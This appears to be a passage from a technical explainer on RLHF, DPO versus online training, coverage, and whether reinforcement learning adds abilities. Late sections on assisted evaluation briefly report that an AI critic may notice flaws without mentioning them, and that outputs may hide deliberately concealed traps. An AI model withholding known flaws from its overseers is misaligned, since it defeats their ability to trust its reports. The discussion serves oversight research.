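The first argument is about consistency. Even skilled annotators write answers of very uneven quality, and SFT teaches the model to reproduce the poor ones too. The same people arguably disagree less when they compare two answers, so the reward model quickly learns to give the worst answers low scores. This argument only requires annotators to recognise bad work, and the developers support it with evidence that the worst answers gradually disappeared in successive versions of the model.

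The developers also argue that the model sometimes writes answers that even the best annotators would not have written, and that people can still say which of two such answers is better. They compare this to art, which many people can appreciate and criticise without being accomplished artists. If they are right, training on comparisons can make a model's answers better than the best demonstration. But the disappearance of bad answers is not evidence for this, and the analogy with art is only suggestive. The developers also say that the skill of the best annotators limits a model trained by SFT. The limit is lower for a perfect imitator sampled normally, because it only matches the annotators' average.

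### The analogy with P and NP

Supporters of the claim that judging is easier than producing often appeal to the P versus NP problem in computer science. P is the class of problems that a computer can solve in a time that grows no faster than some power of the problem's size. NP is the class for which it can check a proposed solution that quickly. One example is finding a round trip that visits every town on a road map exactly once, which mathematicians call a Hamiltonian cycle. Checking a proposed trip through 20 towns means looking up 20 roads, but finding one may mean searching through a large part of the 60 million billion possible trips. Most computer scientists believe, though nobody has proved, that P and NP differ, which would mean that some problems have solutions that are quick to check but no quick method of finding them.

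Jan Leike, the first author of the 2018 proposal, used this example in a 2022 essay, *Why I’m optimistic about our alignment approach*, to support the principle that evaluation is easier than generation. He added that spectators can tell who is winning a match they could never play in, and that buyers can compare phones they could never build. He also noted that writing a paper for the machine-learning conference NeurIPS takes perhaps 1,000 hours and reviewing it about 12, yet separate committees reviewing the same papers agreed on 77% of decisions to accept or reject. That figure is less impressive than it looks, because NeurIPS accepts roughly a quarter of submissions, and two committees choosing at random at that rate would agree more than 60% of the time.

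The comparison with P and NP covers only problems with an exact test for a correct answer, and no such test exists for a good summary. Even among exact problems, judging an answer is sometimes harder than producing one. Leike points out that writing your own signature is easier than telling whether a given squiggle is genuine. Encrypting a picture of a dog is also easy, but telling whether some scrambled data is an encrypted picture of a dog is very hard.

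P and NP also concern time rather than ability, because anyone who can check solutions could eventually find one by checking every candidate. Similarly, a demonstrator who seldom writes D could write 16 summaries of the same post and keep the best, as best-of-16 does, and the result would be a D more often than not. People rarely have the patience for this, but a model produces candidates quickly. RLHF can therefore improve on the demonstrations even if labellers could, with enough attempts, have written every response they see.

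### Why a reward model adds no information

DPO, the method used in the experiments on pairs of weak responses, trains the policy directly on the comparisons, without a separate reward model or reinforcement learning. It fits the policy's implicit reward, r_π(x, y) = β · log( π(y | x) / π_ref(y | x) ), to those comparisons. In the four-summary example, with enough comparisons, the implicit rewards will differ by exactly as much as the true qualities, and the policy with those implicit rewards is the RLHF optimum.

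Training on preferences can beat the demonstrations because of the comparisons, which DPO can also use. Why reinforcement learning on a reward model often beats DPO is therefore a separate question, about offline and online training. Standard DPO is offline because it learns from a fixed set of comparisons. In online training, the policy writes new responses and a reward model scores them.

Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues (2025) explain in *All Roads Lead to Likelihood* why the success of online training is puzzling. Everything a reward model learns about people's preferences comes from the comparisons. By the data-processing inequality from information theory, no computation on the comparisons can increase the information they carry. Letting the policy write new summaries adds no human judgements, because the reward model labels those summaries. Going through a reward model can therefore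 lose information but not add any, yet academic, industrial and open-source evaluations have repeatedly found that online methods do better.

Swamy and colleagues prove that in ideal conditions the two routes lead to the same policy. Suppose that the reward model can represent exactly the same functions as the implicit reward r_π. Fitting r̂ and fitting r_π then means minimising the same loss over the same set of functions, so both end at the same function. If DPO produces the policy π_DPO, the reward model must be

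r̂(x, y) = β · log( π_DPO(y | x) / π_ref(y | x) )

apart from a constant for each prompt. Reinforcement learning then seeks the policy proportional to π_ref · exp(r̂/β), and

π_ref · exp(r̂/β) = π_ref · ( π_DPO / π_ref ) = π_DPO

The result holds for any number of comparisons, however poorly they cover the possible responses. It assumes perfect optimisation and a network flexible enough to represent the best-fitting policy. Developers usually build the reward model from the same network as the policy, so the two sets of functions should be similar. If they are, the theorem suggests a tie.

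### How a simple reward narrows the search

Swamy and colleagues suggest that online training still does better because the reward is often simpler than the policy that maximises it. Neural networks tend to learn simple functions from less data, even when they are large enough to represent complicated ones. In a maze, for example, a learner can work out the reward from a few routes that reach the exit without going through a wall, but to learn the best policy directly, it needs examples showing which way to turn at every junction.

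Text has a similar structure, because a language model writes one token at a time. The optimal policy chooses each token with probability

π*(next token | text so far) ∝ π_ref(next token | text so far) · E_ref[ exp(r/β) ]

where the average is over all the ways in which π_ref might finish the response after that token. Suppose that one opening always leads to a summary worth 2, while another leads to a summary worth 4 one time in ten and otherwise to a worthless one. At β = 1 the averages are 7.4 and 6.4, so optimisation favours the safe opening. If π_ref finished the risky opening well two times in ten, its average would be 11.7 and optimisation would favour that one instead. A policy has to get such calculations right at every token. A reward model that scores finished summaries can ignore them.

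On this account, the first stage of RLHF finds a fairly simple reward that fits the comparisons, and reinforcement learning then finds the optimal policy for that reward. RLHF therefore chooses only among policies that are optimal for simple rewards, whereas DPO chooses among all policies. The comparisons carry no more information in RLHF, but there are fewer policies to distinguish. Swamy and colleagues prove that if the network can represent those optimal policies, RLHF gives the same result as fitting the comparisons directly within the smaller set. They know of no practical way to impose that restriction on DPO. With unlimited comparisons, RLHF's advantage should vanish, because the data would then determine the whole policy.

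Shi, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding the Performance Gap in Preference Learning*, construct a task in which such an advantage provably exists. Each response has two tokens, and the reward for the first depends on only k of its d features. An explicit reward model that favours rewards with few features needs on the order of k · log d comparisons. DPO needs on the order of d, because its implicit reward for the first token also has to reflect how π_ref would choose the second. Ignoring constants, if k = 10 and d = 10,000, the explicit model needs about 90 comparisons and DPO needs 10,000. They also trained a 774-million-parameter GPT-2 model on 1,000 to 9,000 real comparisons. As the data became scarcer, the explicit reward model did better than the implicit one.

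The same work shows that the advantage can reverse. With unlimited data, RLHF does at least as well as DPO, and sometimes better, when the reward model can represent the true reward but the policy network is too weak to represent the optimal policy. When the policy network can represent the optimal policy but the reward model is too weak to represent the true reward, DPO does at least as well as RLHF. Shi and colleagues think a weak policy network is the more common problem in practice.

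### The experiments on Reddit summaries

Swamy and colleagues tested their explanation on the Reddit posts and comparisons that OpenAI had collected, using open Pythia models of 1.4 to 6.9 billion parameters. To make online and offline training differ only in the data, they started both from the same SFT model, used the same human comparisons and minimised the same DPO loss with the same settings. For online training, they first fitted a reward model to the comparisons. The policy then wrote 25 summaries of each post, the reward model ranked them, and the highest-ranked and lowest-ranked summaries became a new pair for DPO.

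OpenAI's GPT-4o judged each summary against the human-written one for the same post. The win rates below, from the revised version of *All Roads Lead to Likelihood*, are averages over three training runs.

| Training | 1.4 billion parameters | 2.8 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| SFT only | 26.2% | 30.5% |
| Offline DPO | 49.7% | 54.9% |
| Offline DPO, two passes over the data | 52.2% | not reported |
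| Online DPO, starting from SFT | 56.1% | 60.8% |
| Online DPO, starting from offline DPO | 59.3% | 59.4% |

Most of the improvement over SFT came from the comparisons, without online training. Offline DPO raised the smaller model's win rate by 23.5 points, and online training from the same starting point raised it by 29.9. For the larger model, the gains were 24.4 and 30.3 points. By GPT-4o's judgement, offline DPO alone took the smaller model from losing about three times in four to near parity with the human summaries, which is most of the improvement this report has to explain.

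A further round of online training on top of offline DPO still improved the smaller model by 9.6 points without any new human judgements, 7.1 points more than a second pass of offline DPO did. In an earlier version of the work, online training from the SFT model beat offline DPO by a roughly constant 10 to 12 points as the researchers varied the amount of preference data, but the same comparison in the table gives gaps of about 6 points. Each run used 600 test posts, which gives a standard error of about 2 points, so the gap is probably real but its size is uncertain.

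Next they looked for signs that judging these summaries is easier than writing them. When choosing the best of up to 25 summaries from the largest policy, a reward model with 1.4 billion parameters did about as well as one with 6.9 billion. A larger reward model did not help the smallest policy either, whereas a larger policy produced better summaries. This fits the idea of a simple reward, but all the reward models learned from the same comparisons, and the larger ones may have needed more data to show an advantage.

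If the explanation is right, online training should stop helping when judging is no easier than writing. Swamy and colleagues tried to create that situation in two ways. In one experiment, the policy wrote two-word summaries, which require almost no planning. GPT-4o supplied the training pairs, the preferences and the reference summaries. The win rate was 21.9% after offline DPO and 23.2% after a further round of online training. That is a gain of 1.3 points, compared with 9.6 for full summaries.

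The other experiment used a more complicated reward, ROUGE-L, which scores a summary by how many words of a human reference summary appear in it in the same order. To compute it, a reward model would in effect need to have learned the reference summary for every post, and a model that had learned them could write them out. Online training changed the score from 0.354 to 0.352. A second pass of offline DPO raised it to 0.358, so the score could still be improved.

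Both results matched the predictions, but the ROUGE-L test is weaker evidence. A reward model without access to the reference summary will rank summaries poorly, and training on poor rankings should not help under any theory. The two-word test is harder to explain another way, although such short summaries may also leave less room for any method to improve.

### Other explanations for the online advantage

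Swamy and colleagues tested some of the rival explanations, which make different predictions. One is that the additional examples make optimisation easier even though they are redundant, much as filling in more squares makes a Sudoku easier. When they nearly tripled the number of posts used for online training, the win rates rose by only about half a point. Another is that reward models benefit more than policies from varied data. When they replaced the human comparisons with pairs written by the SFT model alone and labelled by GPT-4o, a round of online training on top of offline DPO still raised the win rate from 56.8% to 65.2%.

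Another possible explanation for the gap between online and offline training is the KL penalty. Online training measures the divergence from π_ref on the policy's own responses, while offline DPO can control it only on responses in its dataset. Swamy and colleagues accept that this contributes to the gap but doubt that it is the whole cause, because adding the missing penalty to DPO does not completely close the gap, and some offline methods perform well without that penalty.

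Swamy and colleagues also found that explicit reward models predicted held-out human preferences better than DPO's implicit rewards did. At 1.4 billion parameters, the average likelihood was 0.593 for the explicit models and 0.526 for the implicit rewards. The explicit models were also better at picking the best of many new summaries. This difference could explain the online advantage by itself. The two networks are nearly identical and learn from the same data, but the researchers argue that the implicit reward is harder to learn because it has to encode a whole policy.

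Razin, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?*, dispute the claim that DPO's reward is less accurate because DPO must learn to generate good responses as well as recognise them. They prove that DPO can learn to recognise good responses without learning to generate them. An implicit reward can score every correct response above every incorrect one by a margin δ while the total probability of correct responses grows by a factor of at most exp(δ/β). If π_ref gives correct responses a probability of one in a billion and δ/β is 2, that probability need not rise above about seven in a billion, so the model could rank every correct response above every incorrect one and still almost never generate a correct one.

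They demonstrated this with Hamiltonian cycles. Each prompt described a graph, and each training pair contained one ordering of its points that formed a cycle and one that did not. The implicit reward model, a Pythia model with 1 billion parameters, picked the correct ordering in 99.3% of new pairs, compared with 98.0% for the explicit model. When prompted to generate cycles, the implicit model produced no correct ones.

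Razin and colleagues think that implicit rewards are often worse than explicit ones because they depend more on the exact words of a response. Raising the implicit reward of one response may leave the reward of a paraphrase unchanged or even lower it. An explicit reward model uses the network's internal representation of the whole response, which tends to be similar for responses with similar meanings. The researchers trained both kinds on the same general preference data, using six language models with 1 to 8 billion parameters. The explicit models were more robust to paraphrased or translated responses. On mathematics and code, which differed from the training data in subject, the implicit models did as well or better.

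This weakens the explanation based on simple rewards but does not refute it. Razin and colleagues show that a network can learn to judge without learning to generate, at least when the correct answers follow an exact rule, but not that it can do so with equally little data when the preferences are about summaries. Both accounts predict that an explicit reward model will generalise better to new summaries, so we cannot use the Reddit experiments to decide between them. The two-word result favours Swamy and colleagues, because dependence on exact words gives no obvious reason for the online advantage to shrink as summaries get shorter.

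### When checking is as hard as doing

All of this assumes that the labellers' comparisons are mostly right. Individual comparisons can be quite unreliable without doing much harm if their mistakes are independent. If each labeller picks the better of two summaries 65% of the time, the majority of 25 labellers will be right about 94% of the time. A reward model does something similar when it pools comparisons of different summaries that share the same features. But if most labellers overlook the same flaw, more comparisons only strengthen the reward model's tendency to ignore it.

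Shared oversights are most likely when spotting a flaw takes knowledge or equipment that labellers lack. Leike's example is food supplements. Buyers can judge a phone by using it, but they need a laboratory to check whether a supplement contains what its label promises, and the market is full of poor products. The students who checked programs with only two or three simple tests of their own were in a similar position. Optimising for such judgements can favour errors that evaluators reward.

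Factual questions are a difficult case for a different reason. *The Future of Facts* (2026) relates the generation-verification gap to the psychological difference between recall and recognition, as when someone cannot remember a name but recognises it on hearing it. Earlier work had found no gap for Qwen-2 models on Natural Questions, a benchmark of factual questions. The new experiments used invented facts so that the researchers could control the model's exposure to each one, and they found a robust gap only within a certain range of exposure. This is plausible, since a model that has never seen a fact can neither recall nor recognise it, and one that has learned it thoroughly can do both.

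Models can also generate what they cannot evaluate, and *The Future of Facts* cites work on other kinds of task in which models were better at generating answers than at verifying them. This matters wherever language models replace human labellers, as GPT-4o did in several of the experiments above, because a model that writes fluently about a subject may still be a poor judge of other answers on it.

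Leike concedes that evaluating an output is much harder if its author has tried to hide the flaws. His example is computer code that might contain a trap, so nobody can safely run it before reviewing it. Rewriting the program from scratch could then be easier than finding the trap.

### Better judges and assisted evaluation

One remedy is to choose better judges. Coyne (2026) argues in *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* that the right choice depends on why developers consult labellers. If the labellers' judgements are evidence about a fact, such as whether an answer is true, difficult questions need labellers with relevant expertise, and developers may have reason to exclude everyone else. If developers instead want to know what the public finds offensive, a representative sample is better than a panel of experts. However, experts are expensive, and they do not help with outputs that they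 cannot judge either.

Experts can also train an automatic checker. *Verify to Amplify* (2026) studies verifiers that look for the first faulty step in a chain of reasoning. It proves that experts can do all their work in advance if each problem has only a small set of correct chains and they supply all of them. The resulting verifier can improve a weak generator. Some mathematics problems may meet this condition, but summarisation doesn't, because even a short post has too many good summaries to list.

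Leike's own reply is assisted evaluation, in which an AI system helps people judge. In an experiment at OpenAI, labellers who read criticisms written by a model found 50% more flaws than they found unaided. He cautions that this is limited evidence, because the task was not difficult for people and the labellers may not have been very careful to begin with.

In a later talk, *Scaling Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, he describes the idea behind such methods as giving people the easier job, evaluation, and using AI help to make it easier still. If evaluation is easier than generation, a person with an assistant should have an advantage over a generator about as capable as the assistant. However, this argument depends on evaluation being easier, which is the principle it is supposed to rescue. Where finding flaws is as hard as avoiding them, the assistant has no such advantage,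 and the person must also decide whether each criticism is correct.

An assistant might also notice flaws without mentioning them. OpenAI tested for this by training a model to tell good answers from bad, then comparing the flaws it could detect with those it pointed out in its criticisms. Leike reports that the difference was surprisingly small but did not shrink as the models got larger.

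## Whether the better outputs are within the model's reach

Labellers can only reward summaries the model writes, even if they can recognise every good one. They would soon have come across D, the best summary of the beach post. But on harder tasks π_ref may almost never produce a good response, and then even an accurate reward helps little.

### What a rare response costs

The optimal policy multiplies π_ref(y | x) by a factor that grows with the reward, and zero times any factor is still zero. Wu, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Greedy Sampling Is Provably Efficient for RLHF*, work out how large the factor can be. If rewards lie between 0 and 1,

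exp(−1/β) ≤ π*(y | x) / π_ref(y | x) ≤ exp(1/β)

The optimal policy therefore gives nonzero probability to exactly the same responses as π_ref. In *Demystifying the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Greedy Alignment Methods*, Kang (2026) derives a similar bound for learned rewards and concludes that this kind of training only reweights what the model could already produce.

Language models rarely give any response a probability of exactly zero, because the function that turns their scores into token probabilities gives every token a nonzero probability. Developers can create zeros by cutting off unlikely tokens during sampling. In practice, the obstacle is that good responses can have tiny probabilities. If p is the total probability that π_ref gives to good responses, it takes 1/p samples on average to get one, and a set of 1/p samples will contain none about 37% of the time.

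Making a good response certain is much cheaper in KL divergence than finding it is in samples. A policy that writes only good responses, in the same proportions as π_ref, multiplies the probability of each by 1/p. The logarithm of that factor is the same for every response, so

K = log(1/p)

If the probability p of a good response under the starting model is one in a thousand, finding one takes about a thousand samples, and always producing one requires a KL divergence of 6.9 nats. If p is one in a billion, the divergence rises to only 20.7 nats, but the search takes about a billion samples. The 14 nats that OpenAI's larger summarisation policy used would have been enough to confine it to summaries with a combined probability of about one in 1.2 million. The difficulty with rare responses is therefore usually finding them, rather than staying within the KL budget.

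Training can even make good responses less likely. *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision*, a 2026 survey, notes that exact support cannot grow, while finite sampling can shrink the range of responses seen in training. If a good response isn't sampled, it gets no reinforcement, and the policy shifts probability to responses that are sampled.

### Where the probability comes from

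A dataset of demonstrations is a small sample of what its writers could have produced. π_ref has also learned from pretraining, which came before SFT and trained the model to predict text by an enormous number of writers, many of them more skilled than the demonstrators. SFT makes the model summarise more like Reddit users, but with limited data it does not erase everything else the model learned. A model that imitated the demonstrators perfectly would lose the advantage of having learned from more skilled writers.

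The model can also reach better outputs by generalising across prompts. A careless person may have written the only demonstration for a post, but careful people summarised other posts, and the model can learn what their summaries have in common. It then gives some probability to a careful summary of this post, although nobody wrote one.

The model can also combine parts of different demonstrations. One person may get every fact right but write clumsily, while another writes well but leaves out the main point. Because the model writes one token at a time, it can choose facts like the first writer and phrase them like the second. In the experiments with fictional specialists, for example, a model answered some questions that needed facts from two different experts.

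### Recombination in a task with twenty choices

Suppose a task consists of 20 independent choices, demonstrators make each one well 70% of the time, and true quality is the number made well. A demonstration then averages 14 good choices. The probability that all 20 are good is 0.7^20 ≈ 0.0008, or about one in 1,250, so there is a 92% chance that none of 100 demonstrations is perfect. The best of the 100 usually has 18 or 19 good choices.

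Now suppose a reward gives one point for each good choice. A model can learn this reward from comparisons because the choices on which the two responses differ vary from pair to pair. The optimal policy multiplies the odds of every good choice, which start at 7 to 3, by exp(1/β).

| Policy | Each choice is good | Average good choices | All 20 are good | K (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference | 70% | 14.0 | 0.08% | 0 |
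| Optimum at β = 1 | 86% | 17.3 | 5% | 1.5 |
| Optimum at β = 0.5 | 95% | 18.9 | 32% | 3.8 |
| Optimum at β = 0.25 | 99% | 19.8 | 86% | 6.4 |
| Always perfect | 100% | 20.0 | 100% | 7.1 |

A policy that makes all 20 choices well every time has a KL divergence of 20 · log(1/0.7) = 7.1 nats from the starting policy. It gains 6 good choices on average, which is within the square-root ceiling of 7.7. At β = 0.25, the optimised policy's average response is better than the best demonstration in any dataset that lacks a perfect one.

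The policy can learn to write perfect responses without first producing one by chance. A response with 16 good choices gets a higher reward than one with 12, so the policy can learn which choices to make from ordinary samples. If only a perfect response were rewarded, the policy would learn nothing until it wrote one, which would take about 1,250 attempts.

The example assumes that choices are independent, which real ones are not. If careful writers got everything right and careless writers got most things wrong, perfect demonstrations would be common and the model could not improve on the best one. The example also assumes that good choices never clash, but two details can each improve a summary and still not fit together. The reference policy must already make every choice well fairly often. If it made one of them well only one time in a thousand, getting that choice right every time would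 take 6.9 nats, nearly as much as all 20 in the original example. Finally, the reward has to stay accurate for responses better than any that labellers compared.

Something similar happens in experiments. *Pixel is All You Need* (2026) trained small models to reason through a series of image frames. The models first learned from demonstrations that included detours, and reinforcement learning on their own attempts then removed the detours on tasks that mixed text and images. At 130 million parameters, the model trained this way also did better on all six tasks than one trained with SFT on optimal demonstrations, scoring 84.6% against 39.0% on word problems.

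### Coverage

Coverage describes how much probability π_ref, or the preference data, gives to the responses that a better policy would produce. The simplest formal measure is the largest factor by which a policy π raises any response:

C = max over y of π(y | x) / π_ref(y | x)

A low C means good coverage. K is the average logarithm of the same ratio, so it cannot exceed log C. In the four-summary example, C is 9.15 for the optimum at β = 1 and 20 for a policy that always writes D.

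This measure can make a task look harder than it is. With 20 choices, the optimum at β = 1 makes a perfect response 67 times as likely as it is under π_ref, so C = 67. *Coverage Improvement and Fast Convergence of On-policy Preference Learning* (Kim, Yun and colleagues, 2026) instead uses a measure based on features, the smallest C such that no weighted combination of features varies more than C times as much under π as under π_ref. Taking the 20 choices as the features gives C = 0.56, because the reference policy varies each choice more than the optimised policy does. The reference policy's mediocre responses therefore contain plenty of information about what makes a response good.

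Most guarantees for preference learning depend on some form of coverage. Wu and colleagues prove that with a fixed dataset, the number of comparisons needed to come within ε of the optimal objective grows as 1/ε, provided that the data cover the optimal policy, which is a far weaker requirement than covering every policy. Kim and colleagues cite proofs that in the worst case any learner starting from π_ref needs roughly C samples, even if it can collect new data, and that C can grow exponentially as β falls.

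Kang gets a much faster rate for an easier goal. If the best response leads all others by a clear margin, the number of comparisons a reward model needs to identify it grows only as log(1/ε), where ε is the expected loss from choosing the wrong response. But the best response in this theorem is only the best one that π_ref can produce.

### Copying experts or checking one's own attempts

*Scaling Test-Time Compute Without Verification or RL is Suboptimal* (Setlur, Rajaraman and colleagues, 2025) examines when a model's own range of outputs is more useful than good examples. It compares two ways to improve a base model with n pieces of data. Verifier-free methods train the model to imitate n correct solutions by an expert. Verifier-based methods instead use n attempts by the base model, each labelled correct or incorrect.

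The model can write up to H tokens per problem and earns one point for every token left when it reaches the right answer. If H is 1,000, reaching the answer after 400 tokens earns about 600 points. The expert is the best policy within a fixed statistical distance of the base model.

In the worst case, any method that clones the expert falls short of it by at least the order of H/√n, where H is the output length and n is the amount of data. A simple method that trains a verifier and then optimises against it falls short by at most the order of H/n. If n grows in proportion to H, the cloning shortfall grows as √H while the verifier method's shortfall stays roughly constant, so quadrupling both H and n doubles the verifier method's advantage.

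Cloning does badly here because experts reach the same answer in many ways, some short and some long, and n examples are too few to estimate how often they use each. A verifier only has to score these solutions, not reproduce their variety.

The result needs two properties of the base model. Its solutions to the same problem must vary a lot in reward, and a reasonable share of them must earn clearly more than its own average. Formally, with μ the average reward on a problem, σ a measure of its variation and κ the expert's permitted distance, the probability

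P( r ≥ μ + σ · √κ )

must be at least some constant c on every problem. The bound on the verifier method's shortfall is proportional to 1/c, so a model with few above-average solutions gets a weak guarantee. In the four-summary example with κ = 0.5, the threshold is 1.8, and summaries C and D pass it with a combined probability of 30%. On school competition problems, Setlur and colleagues found that about a quarter of a Llama model's correct solutions passed the corresponding threshold.

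The theorem applies only loosely to RLHF. It measures performance by counting tokens, while a labeller usually gives a whole summary a single verdict. For single verdicts, Foster and colleagues had found that cloning need not get worse with length. The theorem also assumes noise-free labels, but human comparisons are noisy, and Kim and colleagues prove slower rates for noisy preferences than for exact rewards.

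The experiments support the theory, though most of them don't use reinforcement learning. In a toy task, a GPT-2 model had to produce a hidden sequence of five tokens somewhere in its output. As the length limit rose, SFT on correct outputs fell further behind the expert, while reinforcement learning with a learned verifier stayed close to the expert until the verifier became less accurate. When the base model's outputs varied little, SFT did better.

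For mathematics, Setlur and colleagues used Llama models with 3 and 8 billion parameters. They did the cloning by SFT on search traces, each made of several wrong solutions followed by a right one. They compared this with best-of-N with a trained verifier, because full reinforcement learning would have taken too much computation at these lengths. Best-of-N was about eight times more compute-efficient at a fixed amount of training data, and six times more data-efficient at a fixed output length. It also beat s1, which other researchers had trained on reasoning from Google's Gemini, at equal computation. SFT again did better on problems where the base model's solutions were all much alike.

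### New comparisons on the model's new outputs

So far, all the outputs labellers see have come from the reference policy. But once the policy has improved, developers can collect comparisons of its new outputs. In the 20-choice task, one round of optimisation at β = 1 raises the frequency of perfect responses from one in 1,250 to about one in 19, so labellers would see them regularly. OpenAI had labellers compare summaries from later policies, and Meta collected preferences for Llama 2 in batches as the model changed.

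Kim and colleagues analyse the process for online DPO, where an annotator judges new pairs each round. With a large enough batch, each update brings the policy closer to the target π*, so the policy covers the target better. This makes the next batch more informative and the next update more accurate.

Their theorem puts a number on the advantage. Suppose the aim is to bring the policy's parameters within ε of the target's, where R limits how large those parameters can be. Leaving out constants and minor factors, learning from π_ref alone can require

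C / ε²

comparisons, while learning in rounds requires the larger of

R² / ε² and C · log(R/ε)

With C = 1,000, R = 5 and ε = 0.1, the fixed dataset needs 100,000 comparisons and the rounds need about 3,900 in total. Poor coverage multiplies the total number of comparisons in the fixed dataset, but with rounds it affects only the size of the batches. It still matters there because the first batch comes from π_ref and must contain about C comparisons. The analysis also assumes that labellers follow the Bradley-Terry model exactly and that the policy depends on a known set of features.

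Kim and colleagues also propose drawing half of every batch from a fixed design, chosen in advance so that the responses vary in every feature. Two rounds are then enough, no matter how poor the initial coverage is, but computing the design requires a separate optimisation for every prompt.

In their experiments a reward model replaced the annotator, so later rounds added no human judgements. They trained Llama 3 with 8 billion parameters on general chat and measured its win rate against GPT-4 Turbo, corrected for length. The win rate started at 32.0%. Three passes of DPO over a fixed dataset raised it to 41.3%, while three rounds with new outputs instead raised it to 39.8%, 43.2% and then 45.4%. On Reddit summaries, DPO on a fixed dataset stopped improving early and then got worse, while training in rounds kept improving.

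The KL penalty stays tied to π_ref, so the optimal policy π* is the same in every round. Some methods instead penalise distance from the previous round's policy. After m rounds they reach a policy proportional to π_ref · exp(m · r̂/β), as if β had been divided by m. The policy moves further from the reference each round, but Kim and colleagues warn that it ends up giving only its highest-scoring response. One such method, REBEL, peaked at 43.8% in the third round and fell to 42.9% by the fifth.

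### Does reinforcement learning add abilities?

If training only reweights the starting model's outputs, the optimised model should solve no problem that the starting model could not solve with enough attempts. Researchers have tested this on mathematics and programming, where a program checks the answers and provides the reward. They usually measure pass@k, the share of problems for which at least one of k attempts is correct. If a model solves a problem with probability p on each attempt, its chance of solving it at least once in k attempts is 1 − (1 − p)^k. When p is 1%, that chance rises from 1% with one attempt to 92% with 256.

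Yue, Chen and colleagues began the dispute with *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2025). They trained Qwen2.5-7B on 2,000 competition problems and tested it on those and 821 new ones.

| Training steps | pass@1, training problems | pass@256, training problems | pass@1, new problems | pass@256, new problems |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9.9% | 67.2% | 10.2% | 69.1% |
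| 150 | 26.1% | 66.3% | 25.1% | 68.3% |
| 300 | 33.6% | 65.3% | 27.1% | 66.6% |
| 450 | 42.5% | 64.3% | 28.3% | 63.9% |

Reinforcement learning made the model far more reliable but slightly narrowed the range of problems it could solve. Given many attempts at 30 problems from a 2024 contest, the base model solved 23 and the model trained with reinforcement learning solved 19, all among the same 23. Yue and colleagues read the solutions to the hardest problems and found valid reasoning for most of them, so lucky guesses do not explain the result. Training on a stronger model's reasoning, by contrast, raised the share of problems solved at every number of attempts. They conclude that current reinforcement learning stays within what the base model can already do.

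The model can still surpass the demonstrations. If its accuracy on new problems rises from 10% to 28%, its answers are much better on average, whether or not it could have found those answers before. New abilities matter mainly for outputs that the starting model would not find in any practical number of attempts.

Several later studies agree with Yue and colleagues. Yang (2026), in *What Outcome RL Buys*, compared 20 released optimised models with the reasoning models they started from. Solving problems that the starting model got wrong in all eight attempts added at most 2.1 percentage points to pass@1 on any test set, after subtracting the losses on problems that only the starting model solved. The rest of the improvement came from finishing within the length limit and from being right more often. Of 144 physics problems that only the optimised models had solved, 3.5% held up when Yang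 sampled again or read the solutions.

*What Broke & Why* (2026) reports that reinforcement learning on a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model raised pass@1 by 2.1 points but lowered pass@64 from 66.7% to 63.3%. In *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026), the base model, given 64 attempts at each problem, solved all 29 of the school problems that training appeared to have fixed. The same study found that much longer training added modest real gains. *Flat-RLVR* (2026) found that, with up to 256 attempts, 5.4% of problems were solvable only after training and 6.3% only before it.

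The clearest counterexample is *AuXSpec* (2026), which trained a 27-billion-parameter model to write formal specifications of programs. With 256 attempts per problem, the SFT model solved 85.7% of 300 problems and the model further trained with reinforcement learning (RL) solved 96.3%. The RL model solved 33 problems that the SFT model missed, and missed one that the SFT model solved. The gap was still narrowing, from 13.0 points at 128 attempts to 10.6 at 256, so more attempts might close more of it. But the RL model did better with eight attempts than the SFT model did with 256.

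Some of the disagreement comes from how researchers prompt the starting model. *Steepest Paths First* (2026) tested a model with its reasoning mode switched off. The model got 48% of 50 hard problems right at least once, but reasoned validly on only 16%. Reinforcement learning greatly increased the share with valid reasoning, but took the model no further than switching the reasoning mode back on did. The same paper notes that the developers of ProRL, a recipe for prolonged training on several kinds of task, report lasting gains in pass@k. Yang's sample included a later version of ProRL, and on physics all of that version's pass@1 gain at its training length came from finishing in time.

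*Primitives and Paths* (Qu, 2026) argues that the answer depends on what the starting model can do. Qu taught small models two operations on five-digit strings, one that moves the first digit to the end and one that adds three to the first digit. Qu then trained the models with reinforcement learning, rewarding only complete solutions to problems that needed two to four operations in a row. The results for Qwen3-1.7B, averaged over three runs, were as follows.

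| What the model had learned | pass@1 before and after | pass@64 before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Both operations separately | 0% → 0% | 0% → 0% |
| The same, plus 100 examples of combining them | 6.4% → 45.2% | 18.0% → 48.2% |
| The same, plus 300 examples of combining them | 75.1% → 98.8% | 89.3% → 100% |

The first model performed each operation perfectly but never produced a complete solution, so it never received a reward. The second sometimes did, and after training it could solve many more problems within 64 attempts. The third gained mostly in reliability. A Gemma model that had learned only the separate operations also scored zero beforehand but reached 47.6% after training. It had solved 6 of its 2,000 training problems at least once in 64 attempts, which apparently gave it enough rewarded examples to learn from.

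Extending the 20-choice task to 40 choices suggests why pass@k cannot settle the argument. The reference policy then has about a one in 1.6 million chance of writing a perfect response, so it would almost certainly fail in 256 attempts. The optimum for the choice-by-choice reward at β = 0.25 writes a perfect response 73% of the time. Measured by pass@256, this is a new ability, even though the reference policy already made each choice well 70% of the time. If only perfect responses were rewarded, the same model would stay stuck, like Qu's first model.

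Developers can bring such tasks within reach by rewarding partial success. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) sorts problems by whether the model solves them readily, barely or never, because the problems that most need new reasoning otherwise provide no reward to learn from. In Qu's experiments, imitating 100 worked examples was enough to take Qwen3-1.7B from no successes to occasional ones, which reinforcement learning could then build on.

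## How errors in the learned reward limit and reverse the gain

A model that can produce better outputs will move towards them only if the learned reward, r̂, ranks them correctly. Small errors in r̂ reduce the gain, and larger ones can cancel it. Beyond some point, further training makes the outputs worse, which researchers call over-optimisation.

### How accurate the reward has to be

Suppose r̂ is within ε of r* for every prompt and response. Let π̂ be the policy with the highest average learned reward and π_best the policy with the highest average true quality. J(π) is a policy's average true quality, as before, and Ĵ(π) is its average learned reward. Then

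J(π̂) ≥ Ĵ(π̂) − ε, because the two averages differ by at most ε

Ĵ(π̂) ≥ Ĵ(π_best), because π̂ maximises Ĵ

Ĵ(π_best) ≥ J(π_best) − ε, because the two averages differ by at most ε

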